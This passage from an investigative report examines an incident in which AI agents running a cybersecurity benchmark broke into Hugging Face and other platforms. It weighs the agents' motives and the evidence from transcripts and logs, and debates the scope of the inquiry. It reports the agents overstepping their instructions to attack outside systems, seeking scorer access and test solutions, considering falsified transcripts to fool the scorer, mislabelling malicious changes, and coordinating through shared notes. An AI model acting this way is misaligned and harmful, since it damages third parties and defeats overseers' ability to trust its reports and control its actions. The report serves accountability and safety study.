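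The two figures are hard to reconcile. If 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, at least 269 should have had no correct solution. The estimate may be too high, or OpenAI may have counted some solutions that used a different method. Either way, a pass on a truly impossible task would be evidence of cheating.

The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI scored them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without attacking the target programs. Their instructions said that any route other than the specified vulnerability would fail, and the ExploitGym paper led them to expect the scorer to check this by reading transcripts. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

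The agents seem to have seen falsifying a transcript as a way to pass a check they thought was real. In every case the investigators saw, agents whose written reasoning discussed altering transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer. An assessor who knew how OpenAI scored the tasks, but not what the agents believed, could easily mistake this for an attempt to deceive people who might read the transcripts later, because falsifying a transcript couldn't have improved an agent's score.

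That evidence is good but incomplete, because it depends on what the agents wrote and on what GPT-5.6 Sol selected. The misleading labels on malicious changes suggest that agents did sometimes try to deceive people at Hugging Face.

The same beliefs help explain the attack. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other runs, and 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour. It labelled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of them. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and the first two motives often overlapped, since an agent might look for earlier runs to learn how the scorer had treated them.

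The agents still broke their instructions, which were to use only the specified vulnerability, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. The impossible tasks help explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but did not authorize them to use one. It is less clear how the agents regarded assignments from one another. One OpenAI researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators could not look into this under the terms of their investigation.

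### Records from outside OpenAI

Hugging Face published its timeline on 28 July, the day before the outside investigators arrived at OpenAI (Willison, 2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered logs from a third party's server that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with logs from its own platform. Its own monitoring first detected the attack, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

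| Record | What it can confirm | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's transcripts | What each agent did and the reasons it wrote down | Whether every entry is genuine; activity lost in resets |
| Copy of the message board | What agents told one another | Whether their claims were true |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Which actions reached its systems, when, and what they accessed | Which agent was responsible, and why |
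| Logs recovered from the outside server | Commands that agents ran from there | What happened inside OpenAI |

The records agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, and OpenAI's transcripts show agents discovering that their credentials no longer worked. However, Wijk and colleagues relied partly on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for the technical details of the break-in, so their report doesn't independently confirm those details.

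Hugging Face's records were much less clear about who was responsible. Its timeline refers to a single agent, but the transcripts show about 700. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test solutions. This was reasonable, since the only customer content the attack reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. But an agent looking for clues about the scorer could have opened the same files, and only the agent's written reasoning could help to distinguish the two motives.

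The platform's logs are better evidence of restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive cloud command the agent sent used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. The setting is part of the command, so confirming it doesn't require trusting the agent's account. But the setting doesn't show whether the agent wanted to avoid damage or was only testing its permissions.

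Hugging Face's statement that no other customer content was affected is harder to establish, because establishing it requires complete logs and the timeline covers only the actions the company could recover. Its records also can't cover the other victims. The Decoder reports that credentials on four more platforms were compromised, and the investigators' terms didn't allow them to assess targets unconnected with the attack on Hugging Face.

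OpenAI is the main source for events before July. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that OpenAI found agents had been leaving one another notes since training runs in May. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

### Were the terms too narrow?

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, argued in The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He considers the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure more important than what it covered for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that trade secrets do not justify limiting the investigation this way, since outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers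 also protect their intellectual property.

Another concern is that OpenAI could decide whether to invite the investigators back. The investigators write that they knew they might discourage AI companies from allowing future investigations, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions. They note that OpenAI answered their questions, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, raised their usage limits and invited them back twice. After the first visit, they asked for broader data but offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that faster option at first but later supplied most of the data. The investigators regard the arrangement as an excellent precedent.

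The investigators measured how much data was missing and OpenAI supplied most of it, which answers the complaint about incomplete data fairly well. The added data doesn't answer Shlegeris's objection, because it came from the same week in July. Even a nearly complete record of that week can't show how the behaviour developed in training or what the agents did after the 13th.

The table compares what METR had said a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder, with what the investigators had.

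| What METR asks for | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts from one week, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
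| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | Outside the agreed scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The July investigation was a narrower one. OpenAI encrypted the main model and restricted access to it. If OpenAI still has the model and the training data, it could let others investigate the causes later.
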